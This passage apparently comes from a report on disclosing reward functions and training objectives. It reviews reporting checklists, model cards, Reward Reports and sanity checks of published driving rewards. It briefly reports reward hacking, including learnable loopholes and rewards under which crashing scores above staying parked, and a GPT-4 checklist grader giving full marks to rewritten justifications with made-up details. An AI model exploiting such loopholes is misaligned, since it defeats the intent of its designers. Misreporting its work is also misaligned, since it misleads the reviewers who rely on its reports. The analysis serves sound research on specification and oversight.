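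This study measured detection, so it cannot show whether the published reports would have improved. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) tested for improvement in a small trial at *BMJ Open*, which randomised 24 manuscripts whose authors had all submitted a CONSORT checklist. For half of them, a doctoral student who knew the guideline well used the checklist to find the passage on each of eight core items and judged whether it was adequate. He then wrote specific requests, such as to name the exact method used to generate the random sequence, and the editor sent these to the authors with the decision letter. After revision, these manuscripts reported 7.01 of the eight items adequately on average, compared with 5.68 for those given the usual review. One of the main improvements was in the definition of outcomes.

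The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. The result depends on one checker at one journal, and on how the analysis treated six manuscripts that the journal rejected and nobody revised. Blanco and colleagues scored each of these as eight minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is an editorial success. This is a debatable measure of completeness because the worst of these manuscripts get the highest scores, although each group had three of the six.

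There is less evidence about undeclared changes of outcome. Of the 89 articles in the 2023 review *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, 79 only observed discrepancies, and only COMPare tried to correct published ones. *Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a pilot in which two journals were given an extra reviewer who only compared the manuscript with its registration. Authors acted on most of the comments on the 21 manuscripts. The pilot had no control group and was meant to test whether a proper trial would be feasible.

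### Making disclosure a legal duty

Journals can enforce reporting requirements only by refusing to publish, but governments can impose fines. The US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 covers many trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices. Sponsors must register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside these requirements, including early safety trials of drugs and studies of behavioural treatments, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

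Companies seeking drug approval reported trial results much more often after a law required it. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examines trials behind the approval of neuropsychiatric drugs. Sponsors posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 that came under them. Of the 29 earlier trials with unfavourable results, 10 were never published and 7 were published with a misleading interpretation. All six later trials with unfavourable results were published, one with a misleading interpretation. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the sponsors had a strong reason to comply because the agency that enforces the law was also deciding whether to approve their drugs.

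Compliance was much lower across all the trials that the law covers. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials with results due and found that 41% met the one-year deadline and 64% had reported at all. Reporting can be even worse where no law applies. In October 2020, thirty UK universities had 1,468 trials on the US registry with no results more than 395 days after their primary completion date. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counts only four of these trials as subject to the US law, though the true number is probably higher because a court had just extended the law to older trials. Universities and drug companies differ in many other ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

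The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not publicly track compliance with reporting requirements, so Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science built a public tracker of overdue trials, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* The FDA does write to individual offenders. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the most recent letters went to Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026. Without official compliance rates from before and after such letters, it is hard to know whether they affect anyone except the recipients.

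The law also does not ensure that a trial's results on the registry match those in the published article. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the two for late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and early 2017. The results differed in at least one respect for 74% of the trials.

### Reviewing the plan before there are results

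Journals that offer Registered Reports review a study's question, methods and planned analysis before the researchers collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This gives researchers less reason to switch outcomes and lets reviewers improve a bad measure before anyone uses it.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the Registered Reports, 44% found support for their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. The comparison is observational, and researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses or for replications of findings they doubt. Those choices could account for some of the gap, though a 96% success rate is hard to explain without selective reporting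 or publication.

### Why some measures worked

Authors at both *PLOS ONE* and *BMJ Open* filled in checklists, but at *BMJ Open* someone also compared the checklist with the manuscript, and authors received precise requests while they still needed the editor's approval. In PRE-REPORT, giving reviewers the registered outcomes was not enough by itself. Those reviewers also had to judge the rest of the manuscript, whereas the COBPeer novices had one narrow task and a tool that required an answer to every question.

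The evidence against relying on requests alone is fairly strong, because five randomised trials had similar results. The evidence for dedicated checkers comes from one randomised trial of 24 manuscripts and a study of detection. All the evidence on the *Nature* checklist, the US law and Registered Reports is observational. Most of these studies measure whether information appeared in print, and only Registered Reports let a critical reader see that information early enough to change the study.

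A similar rule for RL papers could fail the way the *PLOS ONE* checklist did. An author could write "reward function: page 4" on a form, and the editor could file it without noticing that page 4 omits the discount factor. To prevent this, a journal would need someone to read page 4. That person would also need to read the training code to catch rewards that differ from the published ones.

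## Checklists for machine-learning papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and several of the largest already have rules about what a paper must report. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) made a checklist compulsory in 2019. The current version has 16 questions, none of which mentions a reward.

### From the 2019 checklist to the current one

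The organisers of the 2019 conference wanted results to be reproducible, meaning that a second team with the same code and data would get similar results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist as one of three measures. The organisers also began to expect code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm, and they invited volunteers to try to reproduce published results. Authors answered each checklist question with yes, no or not applicable, at submission and again with the final version.

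A bad objective can be reproducible. Anyone who reruns the undiscounted driving task will get the same crashes as the original team, and if the code has a sign error that the paper lacks, rerunning the code repeats the error. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that shared code may contain mistakes, and they see value in rebuilding an algorithm from the paper's description alone. A team that did this might notice the mismatch, but only if the description were complete, which it often isn't. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Raff of 255 papers, in which 85% of results could be reproduced when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but the gap is so large that many papers probably omitted something essential.

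The current NeurIPS checklist includes questions on ethics, social impact, licences and the use of language models. In the 2026 template, NeurIPS tells authors to justify each answer in a sentence or two and, after a "yes", to point to the relevant part of the paper. The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them, and publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper.

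Nobody is specifically assigned to compare the checklist answers with the paper. The template tells authors that reviewers will treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but the NeurIPS reviewer handbook only invites reviewers to use it as a tool. The handbook also doesn't require them to read supplementary material, where authors may put the full training details.

A "no" usually has no consequence, although according to the template it "will not be perceived well" on two questions, whether the claims match the results and whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce them. For code, the NeurIPS checklist guidelines accept the answer "no because the code is proprietary". This leniency encourages honest answers, since authors who expect punishment for a "no" have a reason to write a false "yes". The definition of "N/A" is harder to defend because it covers both questions that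 don't apply and information that isn't available. An author who has lost the record of earlier reward functions could give the same answer as one who never used a reward.

### What the checklists ask about an objective

The 16 questions cover claims, limitations, proofs, reproducibility, code and data, experimental settings, statistical significance, computing resources, the code of ethics, broader impacts, safeguards, licences, new assets, work with human participants, ethical approval and language models. None specifically covers the reward function, the discount factor, the termination conditions or the history of changes to the reward. Authors could still give some of this information when answering a more general question.

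| Part of the objective specification | Closest question on the 2026 NeurIPS form | What a "yes" can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function and termination conditions | Question 6, on "all the training and test details" needed to understand the results | Anything the author considers unnecessary, or leaves for readers to find in the code |
| Discount factor | Question 6, which gives hyperparameters as an example | Whether the value defines the task or only helps the algorithm converge |
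| Earlier versions of the reward | Question 8, whose guidelines mention "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper" | What those experiments were and what the researchers changed between them |
| Instructions to people who compare outputs | Question 14, on "the full text of instructions given to participants" | The comparisons and the reward model trained on them |
| An AI model that grades outputs | Question 16, on language models that are an important or unusual part of the method | The grader's instructions and weights |

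Question 14 comes closest to what an objective specification needs, because it asks for an actual text instead of "details". But researchers often train on data that someone else collected, and they may then decide that the question doesn't apply. Lupșa (2025), in a bachelor's thesis on the datasets behind highly cited NeurIPS papers, found that 48% lacked details of how the data labellers had been trained.

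In 2022, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published an advisory page, *Paper Writing Best Practices*, with a checklist adapted from earlier ones, including Pineau's. The checklist covers why authors chose their metrics, how many values they tried for each hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate), and how they picked the final one. It counts RL simulation environments as benchmarks, and authors should supply any new ones. The checklist doesn't request an environment's reward or termination conditions, but the environment's code usually contains both, so authors who supply it would usually disclose them. By 2024, ICML had based its guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and was asking reviewers to consider them. ICML's 2026 author instructions contain no checklist. ICML now encourages authors to submit code and promises to consider it in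 decisions, but reviewers are free to ignore the appendices. ICLR, the third of the large general conferences, encourages authors to write a short reproducibility statement in their own words, which lets them decide whether to include details such as the discount factor.

The Reinforcement Learning Conference gives its checklist to reviewers instead of authors. Under its instructions (RLC, 2025), a technical reviewer looks for major and minor errors and gives no opinion on the paper's novelty or importance. An area chair, who manages the reviews, checks whether the technical reviewer has missed any of the common errors listed in the instructions and can assign a replacement reviewer. This resembles the dedicated checking that worked in the small medical trial at *BMJ Open*.

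RLC's list of common errors is mostly about statistics and fair comparison. It includes unexplained error bars, an unstated number of runs and unexplained hyperparameter choices, but not a missing reward function, discount factor or termination condition. The nearest entry is an unclear problem statement, where "we do not know what problem is being solved". A reviewer could reasonably apply that entry to a paper with no stated discount factor, but the list doesn't prompt them to do so. *Call for Papers* (Saha, 2025) includes AI alignment and RLHF among the topics for RLC's 2026 meeting, so adding a few words to the reviewers' list would affect many of the papers whose objectives matter most.

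Two checklists from outside these conferences cover neighbouring fields, but neither has an item for a reward function. REFORMS, from 2024, is for scientists who use machine learning as a research tool, and much of it concerns errors such as leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of CONSORT for trials of medical AI, has items on which version of an algorithm the trial used, how staff handled its inputs and how its output contributed to clinical decisions. It treats the algorithm as a finished product, so a trial report can satisfy it without explaining what the developers trained the algorithm to maximise.

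### Effects on authors and reviewers

The clearest change was in code sharing. Pineau and colleagues report that fewer than half of accepted NeurIPS papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. The checklist may not have caused this increase, since there was no control group and sharing was already becoming more common. ICML reached 67% in 2019 with a policy that only encouraged authors to submit code and promised to take it into account.

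Submitting code with a paper doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. NeurIPS reviewers reported in 5,298 cases that a paper came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases (43%), more than the organisers expected, and found it useful in 1,315. Pineau and colleagues do not record what the reviewers looked for, but few would have had a reason to compare the coded reward with the published one.

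There is little evidence on whether authors answer checklist questions truthfully. About 40% of authors stated at submission that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The remaining authors may have answered wrongly, or their reviewers may have overlooked a link. The code question is about the easiest on the form to verify, so confirmation rates for vaguer questions could well be lower. Authors also chose "not applicable" for error bars in 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. Pineau and colleagues list as open questions whether the answers are accurate and whether the checklist improves papers at all.

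Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a submission, and those reviewers gave higher scores. Pineau and colleagues find this encouraging, but careful authors probably write both better papers and better checklist answers, which could explain the higher scores.

In 2024, NeurIPS tried using a language model for some of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that sent GPT-4 one checklist question at a time, with the author's answer and the text of the paper. GPT-4 returned comments and a score. Volunteers submitted papers to the tool 234 times before the conference deadline, and reviewers never saw the results.

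Among the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. The scores support the complaint about strictness, since every submission received "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half received it on 12 or more. An editor could not have used such common ratings to pick out the badly reported papers.

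Authors submitted the same paper twice in 40 cases, and in 39 of them they changed at least one checklist justification. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. The added length may reflect improvements to the papers or only more wording. To test how much wording alone could raise scores, Goldberg and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds while the papers stayed the same. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The checking tool gave full marks to some new justifications that described hardware not mentioned in the paper or gave a made-up address for the code.

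GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably catch many of these fabrications by searching the paper for them. But even a better model would need the training code to catch a false statement in the paper itself, and the NeurIPS tool did not open links to code repositories.

### Choosing results after seeing them

Outcome switching has a close equivalent in machine learning, where it is easier to do because most experiments take little effort to repeat and no registry records the attempts. Researchers can choose the metric, benchmark tasks, rival methods (baselines) or random seeds after seeing which choice looks best. A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so the same code can produce different policies with different seeds. Researchers can also adjust the reward between runs and publish only the last version.

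Suppose an algorithm's scores vary by chance, following a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of five runs will average about 112, and the best of 20 about 119. Now suppose a researcher tries 20 hyperparameter settings for a new method, which performs as well as an older method at every setting, and runs the older method once with its default settings. The new method's best score will be about 19 points higher on average. RLC's instructions warn reviewers that such comparisons are misleading.

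The choice of metric can hide failures. Suppose one algorithm scores 0, 10, 80, 80, 80, 80, 90 and 100 in eight runs, and another scores 70 every time. The second has the higher mean, 70 against 65. But the first has the higher interquartile mean, 80 against 70, because this metric drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs, including the two in which the first algorithm failed. RLC therefore tells reviewers to expect a justification when a paper uses it. An even simpler way to hide failures is to choose which benchmarks to report. If two methods are equally good, the new one will win on about five of ten tasks, and a paper that shows only those five will make it look better on every task.

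Pineau and colleagues cite several studies in which methods published as improvements were often no better than older ones after a more thorough hyperparameter search, or even after a change of random seed. These studies show that the comparisons were unreliable, but not how often researchers deliberately picked favourable results. Researchers who spend much longer tuning a new method than a baseline may not think of this as selection.

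Readers can allow for selection only if they know how many attempts were made. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, which the main conference on language processing used in 2021, asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the bounds of each hyperparameter. With those figures, a reader of the invented example could work out that luck would produce a 19-point lead. The current NeurIPS form asks how authors chose their hyperparameters and whether the project used more computing power than the reported experiments, but it does not ask for the number of runs.

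### Preregistration

Counting attempts after the fact depends on honest records. Preregistration avoids this by having researchers commit to a plan before they run the main experiments. NeurIPS hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but none of the large machine-learning conferences adopted it for ordinary papers. One likely reason is that a registration date is weaker evidence than it is in medicine. A trial cannot enrol patients without an ethics committee knowing, whereas a researcher with a simulator can run the whole experiment in private and then "preregister" the result. The work is also exploratory, and engineers expect to revise a method many times before it works, so a plan fixed too early would be full of declared changes.

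The conference Robotics: Science and Systems has built something similar into its main review process for 2027. Its *Call for Papers* requires authors to first submit a short paper with a complete problem statement, hypotheses and methods. Experiments may be preliminary or missing. Reviewers either reject the paper or, after the authors reply, send a list of the evaluations and extensions that the final version must contain. Authors then have about seven weeks to do the work. The programme committee checks that they followed the list and will not reject a paper because its results are negative.

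The scheme is weaker than a Registered Report because approval of the plan does not guarantee publication. The committee must still find the final results scientifically valuable, so authors have some incentive to make them look interesting. RSS also intends the scheme to filter submissions in stages, because it expects a very large number of them. The first deadline was 4 December 2026, so evidence of any effect is at least several months away.

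For RL papers, the timing of review matters more than the guarantee. If the first submission includes the reward function and the rest of the task specification, reviewers can object before the main training runs. But the call does not explicitly request a reward function, and five pages of content leave little room to add one.

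## Model cards, system cards and Reward Reports

Conference checklists apply to research papers, but companies release many widely used AI systems without a conference paper. The main public record is often a model card or its longer version, a system card. Researchers designed the model card for models that learn once from a fixed dataset, and it has no standard place for a reward function. Reward Reports, a less well-known format from 2022, were an attempt to fill that gap.

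### Finished models and finished datasets

In 2018, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, and Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets. A model card describes for prospective users what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Its evaluation fields, as listed in Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, include performance measures, decision thresholds and the datasets used for testing. A datasheet provides similar documentation for a dataset. Partnership on AI's *Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles* (2021) groups the suggested contents under motivation, collection, cleaning and composition.

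The engineers who built the undiscounted car, whose step penalty makes a crash score higher than a long drive, could fill in a model card honestly without revealing the problem. If they had tested only ten-step trips, the card would report no collisions. A reader might notice that every test trip was short, but would have no reason to worry without knowing about the step penalty.

Datasheets are more useful for RLHF, because the comparisons that train a reward model are themselves a dataset. A good datasheet would describe who made the comparisons and how the developers collected and filtered them. It would not cover the reward model or the weights used to combine its score with other scores.

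### What AI companies disclose

System cards mostly report capability and risk evaluations, though they also describe safeguards and sometimes disclose errors in training. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting evaluations in such documents, covers how developers ran their tests, so a developer could comply fully without describing the reward.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of company disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, for the flagship model each had in May 2025. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after this exchange, so a low score partly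 reflects how much effort a company put into answering.

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The fall exaggerates the change in company behaviour because only nine indicators stayed the same, the team made several others stricter, and the mix of companies changed. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 for the four companies new to the index. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports still suggests a real decline, as it fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

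None of the indicators' short definitions mentions a reward function, a reward model or a grader. The word "reward" appears in one definition, which is about payments to people who report security flaws. Several indicators come close to parts of an objective specification.

| Indicator | What a company must disclose | Companies that did |
|---|---|---|
| Model stages | All stages of development | About half |
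| Model objectives | The learning objective of each stage, or the nature of the change it made to the model | About half |
| Capabilities taxonomy | The capabilities or tasks that post-training specifically optimised | 7 of 13 |
| Mitigations taxonomy | The safeguards added in post-training | 8 of 13 |
| Code access | Code that lets others train and run the model | 1 of 13 (IBM) |

"Model objectives" is the closest indicator, but it seems a company could earn the point by explaining what a stage of training was for. "We then used reinforcement learning to improve coding" might be enough, although readers wouldn't learn from it whether the grader ran tests, compared answers with a key or asked another model. Another indicator covers the instructions given to people who generate training data. It could make some rater instructions public, but only for a company's five largest sources of such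 data.

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have earned no points for stages or objectives. Anthropic received at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing and training methods, all for data acquisition. OpenAI satisfied only two indicators that Anthropic did not, on bug bounties and the deletion of user data. Wan and colleagues note that disclosure of stages and objectives has declined since earlier editions, and they name both companies and Meta when discussing this decline.

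Companies were much more open about how they want their models to behave. They scored an average of 67% on the four indicators about model behaviour, which include permitted behaviours and the default instructions given to the model. Anthropic scored 100%. Much of this kind of disclosure comes from behaviour documents. Readers can therefore often find out what a company intended but not what its training rewarded, so they cannot check whether the two differ.

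IBM's result shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business. IBM received all 34 points for data, computing and training methods. It sells mainly to other businesses, which have practical reasons to ask how a supplier built a model. Its model was also small, with an estimated total cost of $10 million, and companies that spend much more on training may believe they have more to lose by disclosing. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all compete for customers, so competition alone can't explain why others disclose so little.

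The index measures whether information is public, so a company can earn a point for a statement that no one has checked against the training code. The conference checklists have the same weakness.

### The case against one-off documents

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argued in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that RL needs its own kind of documentation. They wrote that the main risks in ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, whereas in RL they come from the initial specification of the task. Someone therefore has to examine the specification before deployment, and testing behaviour afterwards is not enough.

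Later that year, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a template. They distinguish three kinds of feedback, which a chatbot can illustrate:

- **Control feedback:** the chatbot responds to each message, while the model itself stays the same.
- **Behaviour feedback:** the developers retrain the chatbot on users' ratings, which changes how it responds.
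- **Exogenous feedback:** people change how they write or search because the chatbot exists, so the world that the developers designed it for is no longer the same.

A model card written at release can describe the first kind well. It cannot record the other two, which happen later.

Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why issuing a new card with every version of a model would not be enough. Successive updates can undo earlier efforts to limit harm. Cards do not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it or what evidence would change their minds. And users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the developer changes the model behind it.

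The second reason is the most relevant to misaligned objectives. A company could publish ten cards in a row, each with up-to-date test results, and omit the reward from all of them. The first and third reasons matter less for a company that tests and labels every version carefully, but many companies don't label versions well. Six of the 13 companies in the transparency index had no public protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

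### What a Reward Report contains

The template has six sections.

| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, how to contact them, and the dates when the reward function is in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal and planning horizon, the metrics in the reward, other metrics to monitor, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
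| Implementation | How the designers built and scaled the reward, what the system observes and does, how it is measured, the algorithm, data, limitations and engineering tricks |
| Evaluation | The test environment, results, their validity, and the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, events that trigger an early revision, and the change log |

Some of these fields would reveal faults that are not visible in the reward function alone. Designers must list any metric they used to tune the system, even if it was not in the reward. Suppose a team trains a car on a reward for speed but keeps only the versions with few collisions. The team is then also selecting for few collisions, and another team that copied the published reward without this step could get a much more dangerous car. In the evaluation section, designers are also invited to compare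 the behaviour that results from alternative specifications.

The template is less exact about the specification itself. It includes questions about how designers engineered the reward and scaled its terms, but no field explicitly requires the formula. The planning horizon appears twice, but the discount factor, termination conditions and starting states have no fields of their own. The template also doesn't assign anyone to compare the report with the training code, and it mentions an audit only as an example of something that could trigger a revision.

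Gilbert and colleagues regard the change log as the main difference between Reward Reports and other documentation. Each entry gives the date of a change, the reason for it and what the designers learned. All 13 companies in the transparency index publish change logs for their models, but those logs mainly help outside developers cope with new versions and need not mention changes to the reward.

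### Two reports with a formula

The report on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that opened in 1997, shows what a log of the objective can reveal. MovieLens does not use RL, but its developers have retrained it repeatedly, and Gilbert and colleagues treat its ranking rule as a reward. For each film, the rule is

0.9 × (rank by predicted rating) + 0.1 × (rank by recent popularity)

Each rank runs from 0 for the lowest film to 1 for the highest. Before version 4.0, only the predicted rating counted. Under the current rule, the film that the site expects a user to like best, with a rating rank of 1, scores 0.90 if its popularity rank is 0. A film with a rating rank of 0.9 and a popularity rank of 1 scores 0.91, so it now comes first, whereas the old rule put it second. A user who suspected the site of pushing popular films could confirm this from the report and find out which version introduced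 it.

The second report is about an imagined deployment of Project Flow, a real research tool for controlling traffic with RL. In the scenario, a controller in California recommends speeds to self-driving cars near a motorway exit to prevent stop-and-go traffic. The reward at each step is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0)

Here v is the overall speed of traffic in metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between controlled car i and the vehicle ahead. The constant 25 is meant to discourage collisions, which end the simulation early. Traffic at 20 metres per second earns 20 per step and a standstill earns about 0, so the controlled cars would gain little by crashing to end an episode. The car with the step penalty had no such safeguard.

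The same report gives episodes of 3,600 seconds, steps of 0.2 seconds and 1,800 steps per episode, but 1,800 such steps last only 360 seconds. One of the three figures must be wrong, and the true length of an episode could differ from the stated one by a factor of ten. The report lists the discount factor, 0.999, among the algorithm's settings, which leaves the ambiguity that Knox described about whether it defines the task or merely helps training.

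The imagined log then covers six versions of the controller. In February 2021, real traffic performs worse than the simulation predicted, and the designers extend the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres. In April, officials notice that the controller is holding back diesel vehicles. They start to monitor the problem but leave the reward unchanged, because accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased. By June, residents of a nearby town are complaining about diesel traffic on their streets. Officials consult the log, identify the cause and set up a task force.

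Even in a story written to illustrate the format, the log helped officials explain the harm but did not prevent it. They had recorded the warning about ten weeks before the emergency meeting, but the reward did not count traffic that went elsewhere, and no rule required anyone to act when the new metric got worse. The report is also inconsistent about whether version 0.3 or 0.4 first recorded the diesel problem, which matters because its purpose is to date changes.

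### BlenderBot 3 and the limits of outside authors

The main example in the paper is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report from Meta's public documents and correspondence with the chatbot's designers. Meta had released an unusual amount of material, including a model card, the underlying language model and a logbook of decisions.

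The report still doesn't establish what the system was optimising. One section lists three possible goals (keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, and some mix of the two within safety limits) and notes that Meta might reinterpret any of them after deployment. Another section describes the reward as minimising safety risk, while the listed performance metrics include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The report gives no formula or weights relating these. The fields for measurement details and engineering tricks are blank. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model or how it would weigh users' votes against labels from paid workers.

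Partial disclosure was still enough to reveal a likely flaw before any retraining, without access to the training code. Users gave a positive reaction to only 4% of the larger model's messages and marked about 1% as off-topic and 1% as nonsensical, with other complaints rarer. More than 90% of messages therefore received no vote. According to the report, people may react only to very good or very bad replies, so the chatbot could be much less helpful or more offensive than its ratings suggest. Because Meta planned to train on this feedback, the gaps could carry over into later versions. Paid workers also agreed with only 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes.

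The change log was less informative. Its entry contains a statement that BlenderBot 3 had received no updates as of January 2023, general advice on what designers should log, and a description of OPT-IML, a separate language-model project at Meta.

The paper contains four Reward Reports, the fourth on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The framework's creators prepared all four, with help from contributor Soham Mehta and Meta's team on the BlenderBot report. They hoped others would add more. In Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, Nathan Lambert, one of the creators, invites the public to write reports on popular systems, reasoning that companies face little regulation and so "the burden of documentation falls on the public".

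Volunteers can organise what a company has published and notice what is missing, as in the BlenderBot report. But they can't supply a reward function that the company keeps private, and they won't know it has changed unless the company tells them.

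## What readers can find in a published reward function

Conference checklists and company documents rarely call for a reward function, but some papers include one anyway. Readers can find serious flaws in these functions with a calculator, as Knox and colleagues showed in their review of RL for autonomous driving. They collected 19 papers, including every one on the topic that they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and tried to reconstruct the full task specification of each.

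Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the authors for the missing details, which they did not always know. One could only suspect that the discount factor had been 0.99. Another did not know how long a time step lasted in simulated time and no longer had access to the length of the route.

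### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues then applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning sign.

| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive instead of for outcomes, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied closely discussed such a guarantee |
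| Preference ordering | Two drives that the reward ranks the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as not driving | All 9 accepted more crashes than drunk teenage drivers have |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that raises its return | Nothing catastrophic, but one team's racing car stuck to the centre of the track |
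| Missing attribute | An outcome people care about that the reward ignores | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Redundant attribute | An outcome that the reward counts twice | No count; separate penalties for collisions and repair costs are an example |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward that the designers adjusted until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their design process |
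| Incomplete description | Missing parts of the task specification | 9 of 10 papers |

A reader can do several of these checks with only the printed specification. Looking for loopholes that an agent can learn to exploit requires a trained policy, and a reader can rarely tell how a reward was designed unless the paper explains it.

Reward shaping is usually easy to spot. The driving rewards included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes, not steering straight and having the turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

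Shaping can also be safe. In the best-known method, the designer chooses a function Φ that scores each state, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Without discounting, this adds 1 for a step towards the goal and subtracts 1 for a step away, so the car gains nothing by going back and forth. Over a whole drive, the added terms cancel except at the two ends. If the designer sets Φ to zero at every terminal state, the total rewards of all drives from the same start shift by the same amount, so the drives keep their ranking.

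### Ranking a crash above a parked car

The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Everyone would agree on which is better. In the lecture, Knox illustrates the check with a reward of +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes earns 3, and a parked car earns 0.

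The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has the same flaw:

r = Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

Here Δd is progress in metres and Δv is the change in speed in kilometres per hour. The other three terms are changes in collision damage (on a scale from 0 to 1), in the share of the car over the pavement, and in the share in the opposite lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car reaches 60 km/h, then swerves fully into the opposite lane and is destroyed at the halfway point. Its return is 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501, compared with 0 for a parked car. The 0.00002 is the penalty for destroying the car, and it is 1/50,000 of the reward for one metre of progress.

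Knox and colleagues estimated these returns for nine of the ten papers. In the tenth, collisions appeared to be impossible.

| Task and main source of reward | Arrive | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, progress along the route | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Roundabout, speed | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Motorway, speed above 40 km/h | 1,357.9 | 673.9 | 0 |
| Town driving, speed with penalties for errors | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 |
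| Town driving, closeness to a target speed | 1,200 | 599 | 25 |
| Town driving, distance from other vehicles and arrival | 549.6 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 |
| Racing game, speed | 1,065,960 | 532,980 | 0 |
| Crossing a junction, arrival with a time penalty | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| Driving in a crowd, penalties only | −31.4 | −2,341.9 | −120 |

In the first seven rows, the crash scores higher than staying parked. One of the seven is a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply. Arriving scores highest in every row, so a learner that can reliably arrive safely has no reason to crash. The wrong ranking matters when safe arrival is uncertain, because under these seven rewards a car that crashes on every trip scores higher than one that stays parked.

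The returns depend on estimated speeds and route lengths. Knox and colleagues left out discounting because the tasks end, but most of the papers they reviewed used a discount factor of 0.99 in training. Applying that factor to the CARLA example at a steady 60 km/h reduces the return for the crash to about 160, which is still far above 0.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

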